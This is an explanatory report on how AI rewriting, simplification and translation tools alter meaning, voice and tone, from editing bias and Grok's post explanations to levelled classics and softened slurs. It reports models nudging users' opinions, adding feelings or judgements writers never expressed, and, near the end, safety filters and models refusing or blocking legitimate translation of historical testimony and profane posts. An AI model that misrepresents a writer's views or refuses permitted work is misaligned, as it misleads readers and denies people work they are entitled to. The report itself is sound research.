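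A model's stated opinions are related to its editing bias but predict it only weakly. Each model completed a statement of belief about each topic, and its answers were scored in the same way. Across models and topics, the correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in editing bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17).

Atheism is the clearest exception. The models' answers to direct questions about atheism were positive, but their rewrites tended to shift posts against it. Gemma rewrote a claim that Jesus never existed to say that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today". A company that tests a model only with opinion questions would miss this shift.

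### One instruction to Grok

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined X's "Explain this post" button, which asks Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for background on a post. Readers still see the original post, but the explanation can change how they interpret it.

X has published the prompt behind the button, so the researchers could reproduce it. They chose 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, and had Grok explain each post five times, using three bullet points each time. This produced 1,170 claims, which GPT-5.4 sorted by stance.

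When a post was pro-choice, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported its position, compared with more than half when a post was pro-life. The shares opposing the post's position were 10 percent and 4 percent, respectively. After adjustment for repeated use of the same posts, Grok supported pro-life posts more often by an estimated 24 percentage points, with a plausible range from 9 to 38.

The prompt contains four guidelines about content, and the team removed them one at a time. The third is to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who objects.) Removing this guideline cut the gap by about 20 points, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. No other removal had this effect.

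The guideline does not mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may never have considered the subject. The posts date from 2016 and cover a single issue, so the guideline could have different effects, or none, on other posts. Still, the models that edited posts mostly moved them towards the pro-choice side, while one sentence made Grok's explanations lean the other way. A platform can evidently change the direction of a bias for every user at once, on purpose or by accident.

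### How small edits might add up

Most of the individual changes in these experiments are modest. To find out what happens when many people use the same model, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a well-known model of how opinions spread, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone in a network has an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, people read what their contacts have written and update their own view:

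new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read

Here λ (lambda) is stubbornness, the weight people give to the opinion they started with. Tsirtsis and colleagues added an AI system that edits each post before anyone reads it. If x is the writer's opinion, the edited post expresses:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

The number v is the opinion toward which the AI shifts every post, and m is the share of the writer's opinion that remains after the edit. If m is 0.9, the opinion in the edited post is 90% the writer's and 10% the AI's.

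Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, which is undecided. Stubbornness is 0.1, m is 0.9 and v is 1, so the AI always pulls towards full support. The first edit moves a post from 0.50 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, which few readers would notice. After people read the edited posts, their opinion moves to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.545. They then write new posts from this position, and the AI edits those too.

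| Round | Everyone's opinion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.581 |
| 3 | 0.611 |
| 5 | 0.654 |
| 10 | 0.708 |
| Eventually | 0.737 |

Opinions stop changing when the pull of the starting opinion balances the pull of the AI. The new opinion then equals the old one, so x = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9x + 0.1). This simplifies to x = 0.14 + 0.81x, so x = 0.14 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.74. A single edit moved a post by 0.05, but the population moves by 0.24, nearly five times as far.

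Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a general formula for this multiplier when everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network:

multiplier = (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The result depends heavily on stubbornness, the weight people give their starting opinion. If it is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the multiplier falls to 0.91 and the population stops at about 0.545, so the network slightly weakens the effect of a single edit. With m at 0.9, the network strengthens that effect only if stubbornness is below about 0.47.

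The result also depends on v, the position the AI moves posts toward. With v = 0.6, the first post moves only to 0.51, and the population's opinion ends near 0.55. The original example assumes that everyone uses the same AI for every post. If half the people do, and everyone reads equal numbers of edited and unedited posts, opinion settles at about 0.66 with the original v.

Another assumption in the model, which is harder to quantify, is that people take every post at face value and learn nothing from outside the network. Real readers may discount a post that sounds like a chatbot, and they also learn from the news, new jobs and arguments with relatives.

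Further simulations used a real network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts and an editing bias estimated from Gemma's actual rewrites instead of a linear one. When 60 percent of users had the model edit their posts about abortion, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round of editing. That was the largest ratio across many combinations of settings, and the shifts were smaller when users were more stubborn.

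The simulations make it plausible that a bias too small to notice in one post could matter across a platform, but they can't show whether this has happened. Friedkin and Johnsen's original model has some support from experiments with people, but Tsirtsis and colleagues say measuring the effect of AI edits would take a large study on a real platform.

### When suggestions change the writer's mind

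In the network model, an edit affects only the people who read the post. The writer's opinion changes later, through what other people write. But there is evidence that an AI's suggestions can also influence writers as they write.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some got suggestions for finishing their sentences from an assistant that the researchers had deliberately biased towards one side. For example, if someone typed "In my view", it might suggest that the death penalty violates the US Constitution.

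In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant were almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who had written without it. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, this was true even of people who had accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent this effect.

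The researchers biased the assistant on purpose, so an ordinary chatbot would probably have a weaker effect. Participants also took the survey right after writing, when the suggestions were still fresh. Completing a half-written sentence is also different from editing a finished text, whose author has had time to form a view. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers, told Science News that he now turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. People who do this also have a draft to compare with the model's output.

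## What happens to voice and literary style?

A writer who drafts a text and then has a chatbot rewrite it may keep their opinions but lose their voice. This matters most when readers come partly for the writer's personality, as in a letter, a memoir or a novel. Researchers have good measurements of what models do to short personal stories, but the evidence for novels is mostly examples.

### Three hundred personal stories

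In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 first-person stories to three models that were current in March 2026. The stories averaged 244 words and came from Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of people talking about their lives. Each model rewrote every story under three prompts. The first prompt was to improve the story "while preserving its meaning", the second was to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", and the third was only to rewrite it.

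Van Nuenen then compared the rewrites with the originals on 13 measures of style. Under the first prompt, each measure moved in the same direction for all three models. The table shows nine of the measures, averaged across the models.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Word length | +9% |
| Sentence length | +7% |
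| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Contractions, such as "can't" | −31% |

Dashes were rare in the original stories, so the first figure looks more dramatic than it is. Still, 72 percent of the rewrites contained at least one dash, compared with 26 percent of the originals.

The agreement on all 13 measures is also a little less impressive than it sounds, because several of them overlap. A text that repeats itself less will score higher on variety of vocabulary and usually lower on its share of very common words. There were also no human editors for comparison, and a person asked to improve a story might well expand the contractions and cut the repetition too. Still, one might have expected three models from competing companies to differ more.

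In one story, a teenager describes a break-up in long run-on sentences and ends, "I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4 fixed the spelling, split up the run-on sentences and changed the last line to "I cannot stop crying." The new version contains the same facts and is easier to follow, but the writer sounds calmer.

### Asking the model to keep the voice

The next table shows how far each model moved the stories under each prompt, averaged over the 13 measures. Changes are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much texts normally differ from one another. Statisticians conventionally call a change above 0.8 large.

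| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve but keep the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Leaving the word "improve" out of the prompt made almost no difference. Asking for the author's voice reduced the average change by 32 percent, but most measures still moved in the same direction. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length for GPT and Claude, which now added a few contractions and shortened the sentences.

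Asking the models to keep the writer's voice cut the increase in emotion words and word length by more than half, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15 percent. A writer who makes this request will probably get a less flowery text, but not one that sounds much more like them.

When Claude was asked to keep the voice while improving stories, individual stories stayed closer to their originals on average, but the rewritten stories became more like one another. Van Nuenen measured how widely the stories varied in 58 features of style. The variation shrank in 78 percent of the features when Claude was only asked to improve the stories, and in 95 percent when it was also asked to keep the voice.

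One of these stories may help explain this. The narrator sees that a stranger in an online group has changed their name to "disgusting trash", and messages them to ask if they are okay. The original gives a plain reason, that the narrator loves to keep people happy, including strangers. Claude was asked to keep the voice, but it wrote "Something inside me shifted" and described a "deep, almost instinctive need". It also added that the narrator felt "not proud, not accomplished", which the narrator never said. Perhaps Claude has one idea of what a personal voice sounds like and uses it for everyone, though the experiment can't confirm this.

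Van Nuenen also tested whether a program could match each rewrite to its source by style alone. With 300 stories to choose from, random guessing would succeed 0.3 percent of the time. The program found the right story for 14.3 percent of GPT's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's. These rates are low, but the stories are short, and the study doesn't show how often the same program could match two unedited stories by one person.

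### From living through events to looking back on them

The models also changed where the narrator seems to stand. Here is an invented story, followed by an invented rewrite that exaggerates the pattern:

> I heard glass break and ran downstairs. Dad was on the floor. I didn't call anyone because I thought he was drunk again.

> Looking back, the sound of breaking glass marked the beginning of a painful realisation. I found my father on the floor and, assuming a familiar situation, did not call for help.

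In the first version, the reader follows the narrator downstairs, knowing only what the narrator knows. In the second, the reader learns from the start that something painful is coming and what kind of lesson to expect. The second version also describes the father's drinking as a "situation", and makes the narrator's excuse for not calling anyone so vague that a reader may judge the narrator more harshly.

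Van Nuenen measured this shift by counting five kinds of wording. The figures are again in standard deviations.

| Wording | Improve | Improve but keep the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs of action or perception, such as "walk" or "see" | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| "I" followed by an action, such as "I ran" | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| Words that give a reason, such as "because" | −0.47 | −0.39 |
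| Abstract nouns, such as "realization" | +0.58 | +0.14 |

The models' changes to style are small to moderate. Asking the models to keep the voice prevented most of the increase in abstract nouns and nearly all of the loss of action verbs, but did little to stop them from dropping "because". Schoolbook editors also dropped "because" when they split sentences to satisfy a readability formula. The models dropped it while making the prose more elaborate, so splitting sentences can't be the only cause.

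Counting words like "because" is a rough way to measure how much explanation a story contains, since readers can often work out a reason without them. Some writers would welcome added reflection, which memoir teachers often ask for. But the teenager who can't stop crying has not had time to reflect yet, and a rewrite that adds reflection gives a misleading picture of how they are doing.

### Do writers become more alike?

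The stories in van Nuenen's experiment became more alike, and a larger study suggests that the same is happening outside the laboratory. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts. Most of them were stories from a Reddit writing forum, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers, dating from 2018 onwards. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and tracked the spread of scores from month to month.

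After ChatGPT's release, the variation declined in all three groups. It's harder to say how much of the decline ChatGPT caused. The abstracts had already been growing more alike before the release, though they did so faster afterward. The estimated share of AI-written texts helped predict later falls in variation for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is also rather fragile, because the statistical test behind it looks back 20 months and the data cover only two years after the release.

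An experiment by Sourati and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They had three older models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, rephrase or correct the grammar of 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. In nine of the twelve combinations of model, request and type of text, the variance of the complexity scores fell by about 21 to 50 percent, the range reported in the paper's abstract. It fell by less in two others, and rose by 23 percent when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

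These reductions sound larger than they would seem to a reader, because variance is based on squared distances from the average. Halving the variance brings a typical text about 29 percent closer to the average, and cutting the variance by 21 percent brings the text about 11 percent closer.

The stories in Van Nuenen's study became more alike even as their vocabulary became more varied. Both can happen at once. A writer may use "sad" four times where a model uses "sad", "heartbroken", "devastated" and "bereft". Each text then has a wider vocabulary, but if the model does this for every writer, their texts all end up with the same four words. Van Nuenen also used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to measure how predictable the wording was. All three newer models made the stories more predictable, GPT-5.4 most of all.

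Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the rewrites hid writers' personal traits. They trained programs to guess a writer's age group, gender, political party and personality from unedited texts, then ran the programs on the rewrites. Accuracy fell by an average of six percentage points. For age, it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from random guessing. For party, it fell from 0.664 to 0.591, still well above the random score of 0.490.

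The programs' errors were skewed. They more often took the writers of rewritten texts for older people, men, Democrats and people with less empathy. Human readers might not make the same mistakes. The programs had learned only from unedited writing, and some of them might do better after training on polished texts. Losing these clues about the writer may suit a job applicant who doesn't want an employer to guess their age, but it would hinder a doctor looking for signs of depression in a patient's messages.

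### What a similarity score measures

Both studies describe these changes as stylistic, with the meaning left almost untouched, and both rely on embedding similarity as evidence. This score measures how closely the lists of numbers that represent two texts point in the same direction. Van Nuenen reports average scores of 0.90 for GPT, 0.85 for Claude and 0.84 for Gemini, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. Sourati and colleagues found that 87 percent of their rewrites scored above 0.95. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for that study, concludes that models make writing more similar "without changing the overall meaning".

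Abdulhai and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. The essays about self-driving cars all moved far in the same direction, and the researchers took this as a sign that the meaning had changed. It is unclear whether a small distance between the lists of numbers that represent two texts should be reassuring, or whether a consistent movement should be alarming.

It helps to see how the score works. For two lists a and b, it is:

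similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Suppose an embedding had only four numbers, measuring how much a sentence is about family, how much it is about death, how informal it is, and whether the speaker forgave someone. The values below are invented, and the last column compares each sentence with the first.

| Sentence | Family | Death | Informal | Forgave | Similarity |
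|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I forgave my brother before he died. | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1.000 |
| I think I forgave my brother before he died. | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| I never forgave my brother before he died. | 10 | 6 | 4 | −1 | 0.987 |
| I granted my brother forgiveness prior to his death. | 10 | 6 | −4 | 1 | 0.791 |

The third sentence says the opposite of the first but still scores 0.987, because the subject accounts for most of the numbers and hasn't changed. Adding "I think" hardly lowers the score. The last sentence makes the same claim as the first but scores lowest because its style is different.

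Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such neat labels, and some models detect negation better than others. But the problem is the same, and it gets worse in longer texts, where one "never" is a smaller part of the text. Scores from different embedding models also aren't comparable, so the rewrites that scored 0.95 in one study were not necessarily more faithful than those that scored 0.85 in the other.

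Van Nuenen's scores, compared with those for random pairs, are therefore good evidence that the rewrites kept the same stories. The comparison doesn't show that they kept the same claims. Testing that would require comparing the rewrites with others that people had already judged to be faithful or distorted.

In some of van Nuenen's own examples, the rewrite changes the claim. A finance chief at a health insurer, talking about careers, says "I wouldn't just shut yourself off" to opportunities. Gemini rewrites this as "I urge you never to close yourself off to the unknown." The casual suggestion becomes a plea, and the speaker sounds much surer of the advice.

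The same problem weakens Abdulhai and colleagues' embedding evidence. If models make every essay more formal, the embeddings will all move in one direction even if no argument changes. The essays themselves are better evidence, because anyone reading them can see that some of the verdicts changed.

To find out how often this happens, researchers could list the claims in each source text and check whether they appear in the rewrite. The Google team that tested Gemini's simplifications did something like this while improving its prompt. But even a complete list of claims would miss changes in voice. Sourati and colleagues print a dozen rewrites of a scene in which the narrator is strapped to a chair. The plain-language version reads "I could still turn my body side to side", while the academic version reads "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained". Both describe the same ability to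 move, but the narrator sounds frightened only in the plain-language version.

### Classics at four reading levels

Several companies now sell software that replaces the words novelists chose. Magibook, a phone app, offers classic novels in easier English for language learners, children and people with dyslexia. It launched in July 2024 with ten books, each in the original and four simpler versions. According to ChannelNews' *New App Uses AI To Whitewash Classic Books For Readers*, which relied on a *New York Post* story, the app changed the opening of Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* from "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times" to "It was a time when things were very good and very bad."

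The new line, which replaces "best" and "worst" with "very good" and "very bad", is clear enough for a beginner in English to understand. But it loses the rhythm that makes people remember the original, and it also loses a joke. Dickens ends his long first sentence by remarking that the noisiest authorities of the time would describe the period only in superlatives. By using "best" and "worst", he has been imitating them all along. Even if a simplifier kept the remark, it would no longer refer to anything, because "very good" and "very bad" are not superlatives.

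ChannelNews also reports that the app replaced all 219 uses of the racial slur in *Huckleberry Finn* with "Helper". The NewSouth edition's replacement, "slave", at least made it clear that Jim was not free. "Helper" suggests that he works by choice, so a child may not understand why anyone is chasing him when he runs away. It's unclear whether a model or the developer chose the word.

The app has grown since then, and Magibook's App Store page now advertises four reading levels, audiobooks and a subscription. The page names twenty books, including *War and Peace*, *Ulysses* and Plato's *Republic*. It says the app changes books to match the reader's level but doesn't mention AI. *Huckleberry Finn* isn't among the books named, but the list is incomplete, so the "Helper" version may still be available.

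In University at Buffalo's *New app uses AI to dumb down, whitewash classic books* (2024), linguist Cassandra Jacobs called the app "alarming" and warned that such versions could give people a different idea of what the stories are about. Her worry is reasonable, but publishers were selling simplified classics to language learners long before they had AI. For example, no sentence in the Penguin Readers edition of Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* has more than two clauses. The publisher states this limit, so teachers know what kind of text their class is getting.

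Twain's novel also shows why a reading level is a poor guide to what needs simplifying. Project Gutenberg, a free online library, gives the original *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* a reading-ease score of 85.9, or "Easy to read". The book is still hard, because of the dialect and because Huck thinks he is doing wrong when he helps Jim escape, so the reader has to disagree with the narrator.

Small changes can also alter a narrator's character. The blog post *We Now Have Readers Who Don't Like to Read*, by Fanna for Books, describes an advertisement for an app that simplifies the first sentence of *The Great Gatsby*. F. Scott Fitzgerald's narrator recalls advice his father gave him in his "younger and more vulnerable years", while the app's narrator says his dad told him "something" when he was young. The facts are nearly the same, but the narrator no longer admits that he was vulnerable,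 and he sounds younger and less stiff than Fitzgerald's.

Some developers try to restore the author's voice gradually. According to its website, Learn by the book, a reading tool announced for mid-2026, uses Google's Gemini to adapt each sentence separately, and the author's style returns as the reader moves up the levels. This is a sensible aim for learners who want to reach the original, but adapting one sentence at a time can easily break anything that spans several. In the site's sample, from a story by O. Henry, pneumonia is a "cold, unseen stranger" who touches people "with his icy fingers". If a model turned that into "Many people became ill", the next sentence, about where he walked, would make no sense.

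### Teaching a model to retell Chinese classics

Children's authors don't usually write literal simplifications. In *Classic4Children*, Chen, Hei and colleagues (2025) compared four famous Chinese novels with published children's editions and tried to train a model to make the same kinds of changes.

Chen and colleagues give an example from *Journey to the West*, in which a monk called Tripitaka travels to collect Buddhist scriptures and meets a demon who wants to eat him. In the original, Tripitaka explains politely that the emperor sent him, apologises for the disturbance and promises to make the demon's name famous. When they asked GPT-4o for a children's version, it put all of this into modern Chinese and left almost nothing out. The human adaptor cut the mention of the emperor and the promise, and added that Tripitaka was trembling with fear and that the demon snarled.

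So here the person changed the text more than the model did. The original scene lets readers decide whether Tripitaka is terrified, well-mannered or trying to flatter his way out. The children's edition tells them he is terrified, much as Charles Lamb told children that Lady Macbeth was a bad woman. Chen and colleagues regard this as good practice, because vivid personalities help children to tell a large cast apart, and they designed their method to imitate it:

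1. GPT-4o rates the 50 most frequently named characters in each novel on five personality traits, from 1 to 5, and writes a short description of each. It also lists who is related to whom or what in each passage.
2. The researchers add this information to the original passages and train a smaller model, Qwen2-7B, to produce the matching passages from the children's editions. They had 2,686 pairs for training and 300 for testing.
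3. The model then writes several versions of a passage, a formula scores them for readability, and further training makes the model favour the higher-scoring ones.
4. When the finished model writes, it looks a few words ahead and prefers continuations that the formula scores well.

The method did better than existing models in both automatic tests and human ratings. But the readability formula has a weakness that the older American ones share. It is:

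score = 0.3 × (adverbs and conjunctions) + 0.4 × (common characters) + 0.3 × (shortening)

The first two parts are highest when a passage resembles typical children's editions. The third, which has a weight of 0.3, is 1 minus the length of the new text divided by the length of the old. Cutting a passage to 60 percent of its length earns 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 points, and cutting it to 30 percent earns 0.21. The formula gives these points whether the model cuts a dull description or the reason for a murder. Training on human adaptations should teach the model to cut sensibly, but the formula doesn't help with this.

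The personality ratings could also hide how characters change. The model receives one profile per character for an entire novel, so it could describe a coward who becomes brave as fairly brave throughout. Human adaptors simplify characters too, but they usually know how a character has changed by the end of the book.

### Levelled novels in the classroom

Teachers can now make their own simplified versions in seconds. In *We Must Stop Using AI to ‘Level-Down’ Our Students*, Shuller (2026), a literacy coach from New Jersey, describes recommending the tool Diffit to colleagues who were teaching *All Quiet on the Western Front* to thirteen-year-olds. The teachers were to put each chapter into Diffit and give special education pupils a third-grade-level summary.

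Shuller tried this with a pupil who has dyslexia and ADHD. The pupil showed no interest, waited for Shuller to supply the answers and forgot the story between sessions. They then read the original novel together, slowly and more than once, with help on the vocabulary and background, and the pupil went on to join her classmates' discussions of it. This is encouraging, but it is only one case. The pupil also got far more teaching with the second method, so the original text may be only part of the reason she did better.

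Shuller shows what levelling can do to style with a famous line from S. E. Hinton's *The Outsiders*, "Stay gold, Ponyboy, stay gold", which becomes "Keep being good and special, Ponyboy. Don't change." The new line explains the original quite well, but "gold" comes from a Robert Frost poem that Ponyboy recites earlier in the novel, and a pupil who reads only the explanation will miss the connection.

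The reading researcher Timothy Shanahan, whose work influenced Shuller, goes further. On Reading Rockets he argues that children learn more from texts they can't yet read well, and compares giving them AI summaries to hiring someone to exercise for you. His argument is strong when the lesson is meant to teach reading, but weaker when a pupil needs to know the plot in time for a discussion or uses the easy version as a way into the original. Teachers have long printed Shakespeare beside a modern paraphrase for that reason.

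There is little evidence on how automated rewriting affects the tone of a novel. In *Using AI-Generated Text in Reading Class?*, Schwartz (2026) quotes Thomas Juzek, a computational linguist, who says rewriting a passage for another reading level could change its tone or meaning without anyone noticing. Juzek bases this on studies of AI writing in general. Schwartz also describes a 2025 study in which chatbots that were asked to write third-grade and ninth-grade passages produced text several grades too hard. Its lead author says newer models do better if the teacher gives them a long list of requirements.

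### Can a model judge what was lost?

A company that simplifies thousands of pages can't have an editor compare them all with the originals, so it might use another model to do it. *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) tested how such a model's ratings change when good prose gets worse. Moëll took five passages by well-known authors, damaged each in several ways, and had DeepSeek R1 rate the quality of every version out of 10.

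| Change to the passage | Average loss of points |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.4 |
| More generic voice | 2.3 |
| Simpler structure | 2.8 |
| All the changes together | 5.6 |

Replacing the vocabulary lowered DeepSeek's scores by less than half a point, and the result varied so much between runs that the true drop could be zero. Yet DeepSeek's explanations of its scores often included praise for the word choice, so they are not a reliable guide to what affects the scores.

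DeepSeek may be partly right about vocabulary. Good prose often uses plain words, and in another part of the study the literary passages had a lower reading grade than the news articles (7.2 against 12.2). A generic voice also affected some authors much more than others, lowering Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points but that of George Orwell, a much plainer writer, by only 0.4.

Another possibility is that DeepSeek recognised the books. It named the author or title of four out of five famous literary passages in the first part of the study, and it may have rated simplified versions higher because of the originals' reputation. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same passages lost many points when Moëll changed their structure. The study also compares the model's ratings only with one another, and human readers might have marked down the loss of the original words more than DeepSeek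 did.

A publisher who relied on a judge like this would probably catch a version that had lost Woolf's long, wandering sentences, but might well approve one that kept them and replaced half her words.

All of these experiments used short texts. Van Nuenen's stories would fit on a page, Moëll worked with five passages, and Chen and colleagues cut their novels into fragments of a few paragraphs. The examples from Magibook are single lines and a single word. There is very little controlled evidence on whole novels, and the results for short texts could overstate or understate how much rewriting changes a full book. A model given the entire book might preserve a running joke that it would lose in an extract, or small changes to a narrator might add up over hundreds of pages. Readers form their opinion of Huck over more than forty chapters, so testing whether a levelled edition changes that opinion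 would require giving people the whole book.

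## Do models soften offensive or morally charged language without being asked?

Models remove slurs and swear words even when nobody has mentioned them, and they can also weaken or add moral judgements without being asked. The change to "Helper" in Magibook's *Huckleberry Finn* may not be an example of this, because the developer may have told the model to remove the slur.

These changes are easy to confuse. Suppose an employee writes this invented complaint:

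> My manager called me a "stupid cow" in front of customers. It was a vile thing to do. The next day she took me off the weekend rota.

| Effect | Source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Removing offence | "called me a 'stupid cow'" | "insulted me" |
| Neutralising judgement | "It was a vile thing to do." | "I felt this was inappropriate." |
| Adding judgement | "took me off the weekend rota" | "retaliated by taking me off the weekend rota" |

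Removing offensive words from an employee's complaint leaves an investigator unable to tell how bad the insult was. Neutralising the employee's moral judgement keeps the evidence but makes the employee sound less upset. Using the word "retaliated" accuses the manager of a motive that the employee may suspect but has not alleged. A single cut can also remove both offensive language and moral judgement, as when Thomas Bowdler removed the Ghost's condemnation of lust from *Hamlet* because it contained indecent words.

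### Seventy thousand paraphrases

*What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025) tested how often the 2024 model GPT-4o mini removes offence by default. The researchers took 599 expressions from dictionaries, including slurs against women and against Black, gay and transgender people. For each expression they collected up to 45 sentences from web pages, 23,347 in all. The model paraphrased each sentence three times, with only the prompt "Paraphrase the following sentence".

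It refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, or about one in 300. A refusal at least tells the user that something has gone wrong. To find out what had happened in the other cases, ten native English speakers with experience in linguistics rated a sample of originals and paraphrases, without knowing which was which. They used four levels:

1. formal or polite
2. informal
3. derogatory, meaning insulting to a person or group
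4. taboo, meaning obscene or profane

The researchers then subtracted each original's level from its paraphrase's level and averaged the differences. For example, if three taboo sentences had paraphrases at levels 4, 2 and 1, the average shift would be (0 − 2 − 3) ÷ 3 = −1.67.

| Level of the original | Average shift | Paraphrases that stayed at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | +0.16 | 87.1% |
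| Informal | −0.38 | 51.8% |
| Derogatory | −0.87 | 37.9% |
| Taboo | −1.70 | 15.6% |

Inconsistent ratings alone are unlikely to explain why taboo sentences seemed to soften. Sentences at the top of the scale can only move down, so inconsistent ratings would make them seem milder, but would also make polite sentences seem ruder, and the polite sentences' ratings hardly changed. A statistical test confirmed that the downward moves far outweighed the upward ones.

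The scale is a bigger problem, because it mixes offence with formality. Making a casual sentence polite counts as a drop of one level, even if neither version is offensive. There were also no human paraphrases for comparison. A considerate person paraphrasing a slur would have to use a different word, and would probably choose a neutral one too.

In one of the original sentences, the writer greets somebody with a slur for gay men and asks about the HIV risk from oral sex. The three paraphrases keep the medical question but begin "Hello, individual", "Hey, individual" and "Hey there". The original greeting looks like the one that Dan Savage, a gay advice columnist, had his readers use in the 1990s to reclaim the word. If so, the model removed a joke that the writer shared with Savage.

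GPT-4o mini can keep offensive language when instructed to, so its softening was a default. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) compared models on translating Singlish, an informal English spoken in Singapore, with prompts designed to preserve toxic wording, and GPT-4o mini did best. Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to safety training, although they did not test a version of the model without that training.

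Their experiment tested only one small model, which is now old, and there seems to be no comparable test of a 2026 model. Using another model to detect softening may not work well. Ratings from Qwen 2.5 14B, one of six models that rated the same sentences, fell by an average of 0.6 levels for taboo sentences, while the linguists' ratings fell by 1.7.

### When the coarse word matters

The insult is evidence in the employee's complaint, but in fiction an insult may show readers what a character is like. If a novelist has a racist sheriff use a slur and a model changes it to "those people", the sheriff becomes more careful with his words, and readers may think he is less hateful. Subtitlers already have a rule that a translation should keep the same level of profanity as the original, according to *Problems with automating translation of movie/TV show subtitles* (2019).

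Some models soften offensive language unless told to keep it. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, studied four collections of social media posts that people had translated. The translators kept open swearing in all four, but Google's Gemma 2 9B tended to use softer words. In one French post, the human translation has "a pain in the ass of a wake-up", while Gemma's has "a rough awakening". Gemma translated "dont fuck with Merica", from another post, into German as "Störe Amerika nicht", roughly "Do not disturb America".

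When the prompt explained how to treat slang and swearing, Gemma translated the French complaint as "a shitty wake-up", but the same instructions sometimes made it add swear words that were not in the source. They also made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more often, probably because they mentioned profanity. It declined up to 8 percent of the posts in a collection with the instructions, compared with up to 3 percent without them. Nishimwe and colleagues did not count how often Gemma softened a post, so their examples illustrate the softening but don't show how common it is.

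Softening can also mislead a moderation system that translates posts before judging them, since the system may judge a milder post than the one people saw. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), which tested hate speech detection in Urdu, used a translation prompt evidently written to prevent this. The prompt includes an instruction to preserve the tone and intensity, followed by "do not soften or sanitise".

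Standard safety tests for translation are not designed to catch softening. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a paper on a multilingual translation system, says that a good translator should translate toxic language adequately and add none of its own. Later tests concentrate on the second requirement. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) explicitly excludes deleted toxicity from its definition of "added toxicity". *Omnilingual MT* (2026), on translation for 1,600 languages, concludes that current systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the source, but its test flags a translation only when toxicity rises. Such a test would pass a softened translation like "Do not disturb America".

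### Historical documents and testimony

Historians often work with violent or bigoted texts. Osman Agha, an Ottoman prisoner of war held in Austria for 11 years, finished his memoirs in 1724. In *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro translate 755 sentences of the memoirs from Ottoman Turkish into English, one at a time. After two attempts, 174 sentences, or 23 percent, were still untranslated. When Gemini worked from a German translation instead, 19 percent were missing, so the rarity of Ottoman Turkish was not the main cause.

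The cause was a safety filter that scores each request for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual explicitness. It blocked a sentence in which Osman accuses a man of taking a young woman's virginity and says she fears she is pregnant. Tekgürler reads this as an accusation of sexual assault, but the filter rated it as highly sexually explicit.

Another blocked sentence describes how Osman's captors put him in shackles at a blacksmith's workshop. The Ottoman word for "workshop" means "brothel" in modern Turkish, which probably misled the filter. With the adjustable filters off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge", but it still did not translate a test sentence that meant "I am a 15 year old girl and I was sexually assaulted."

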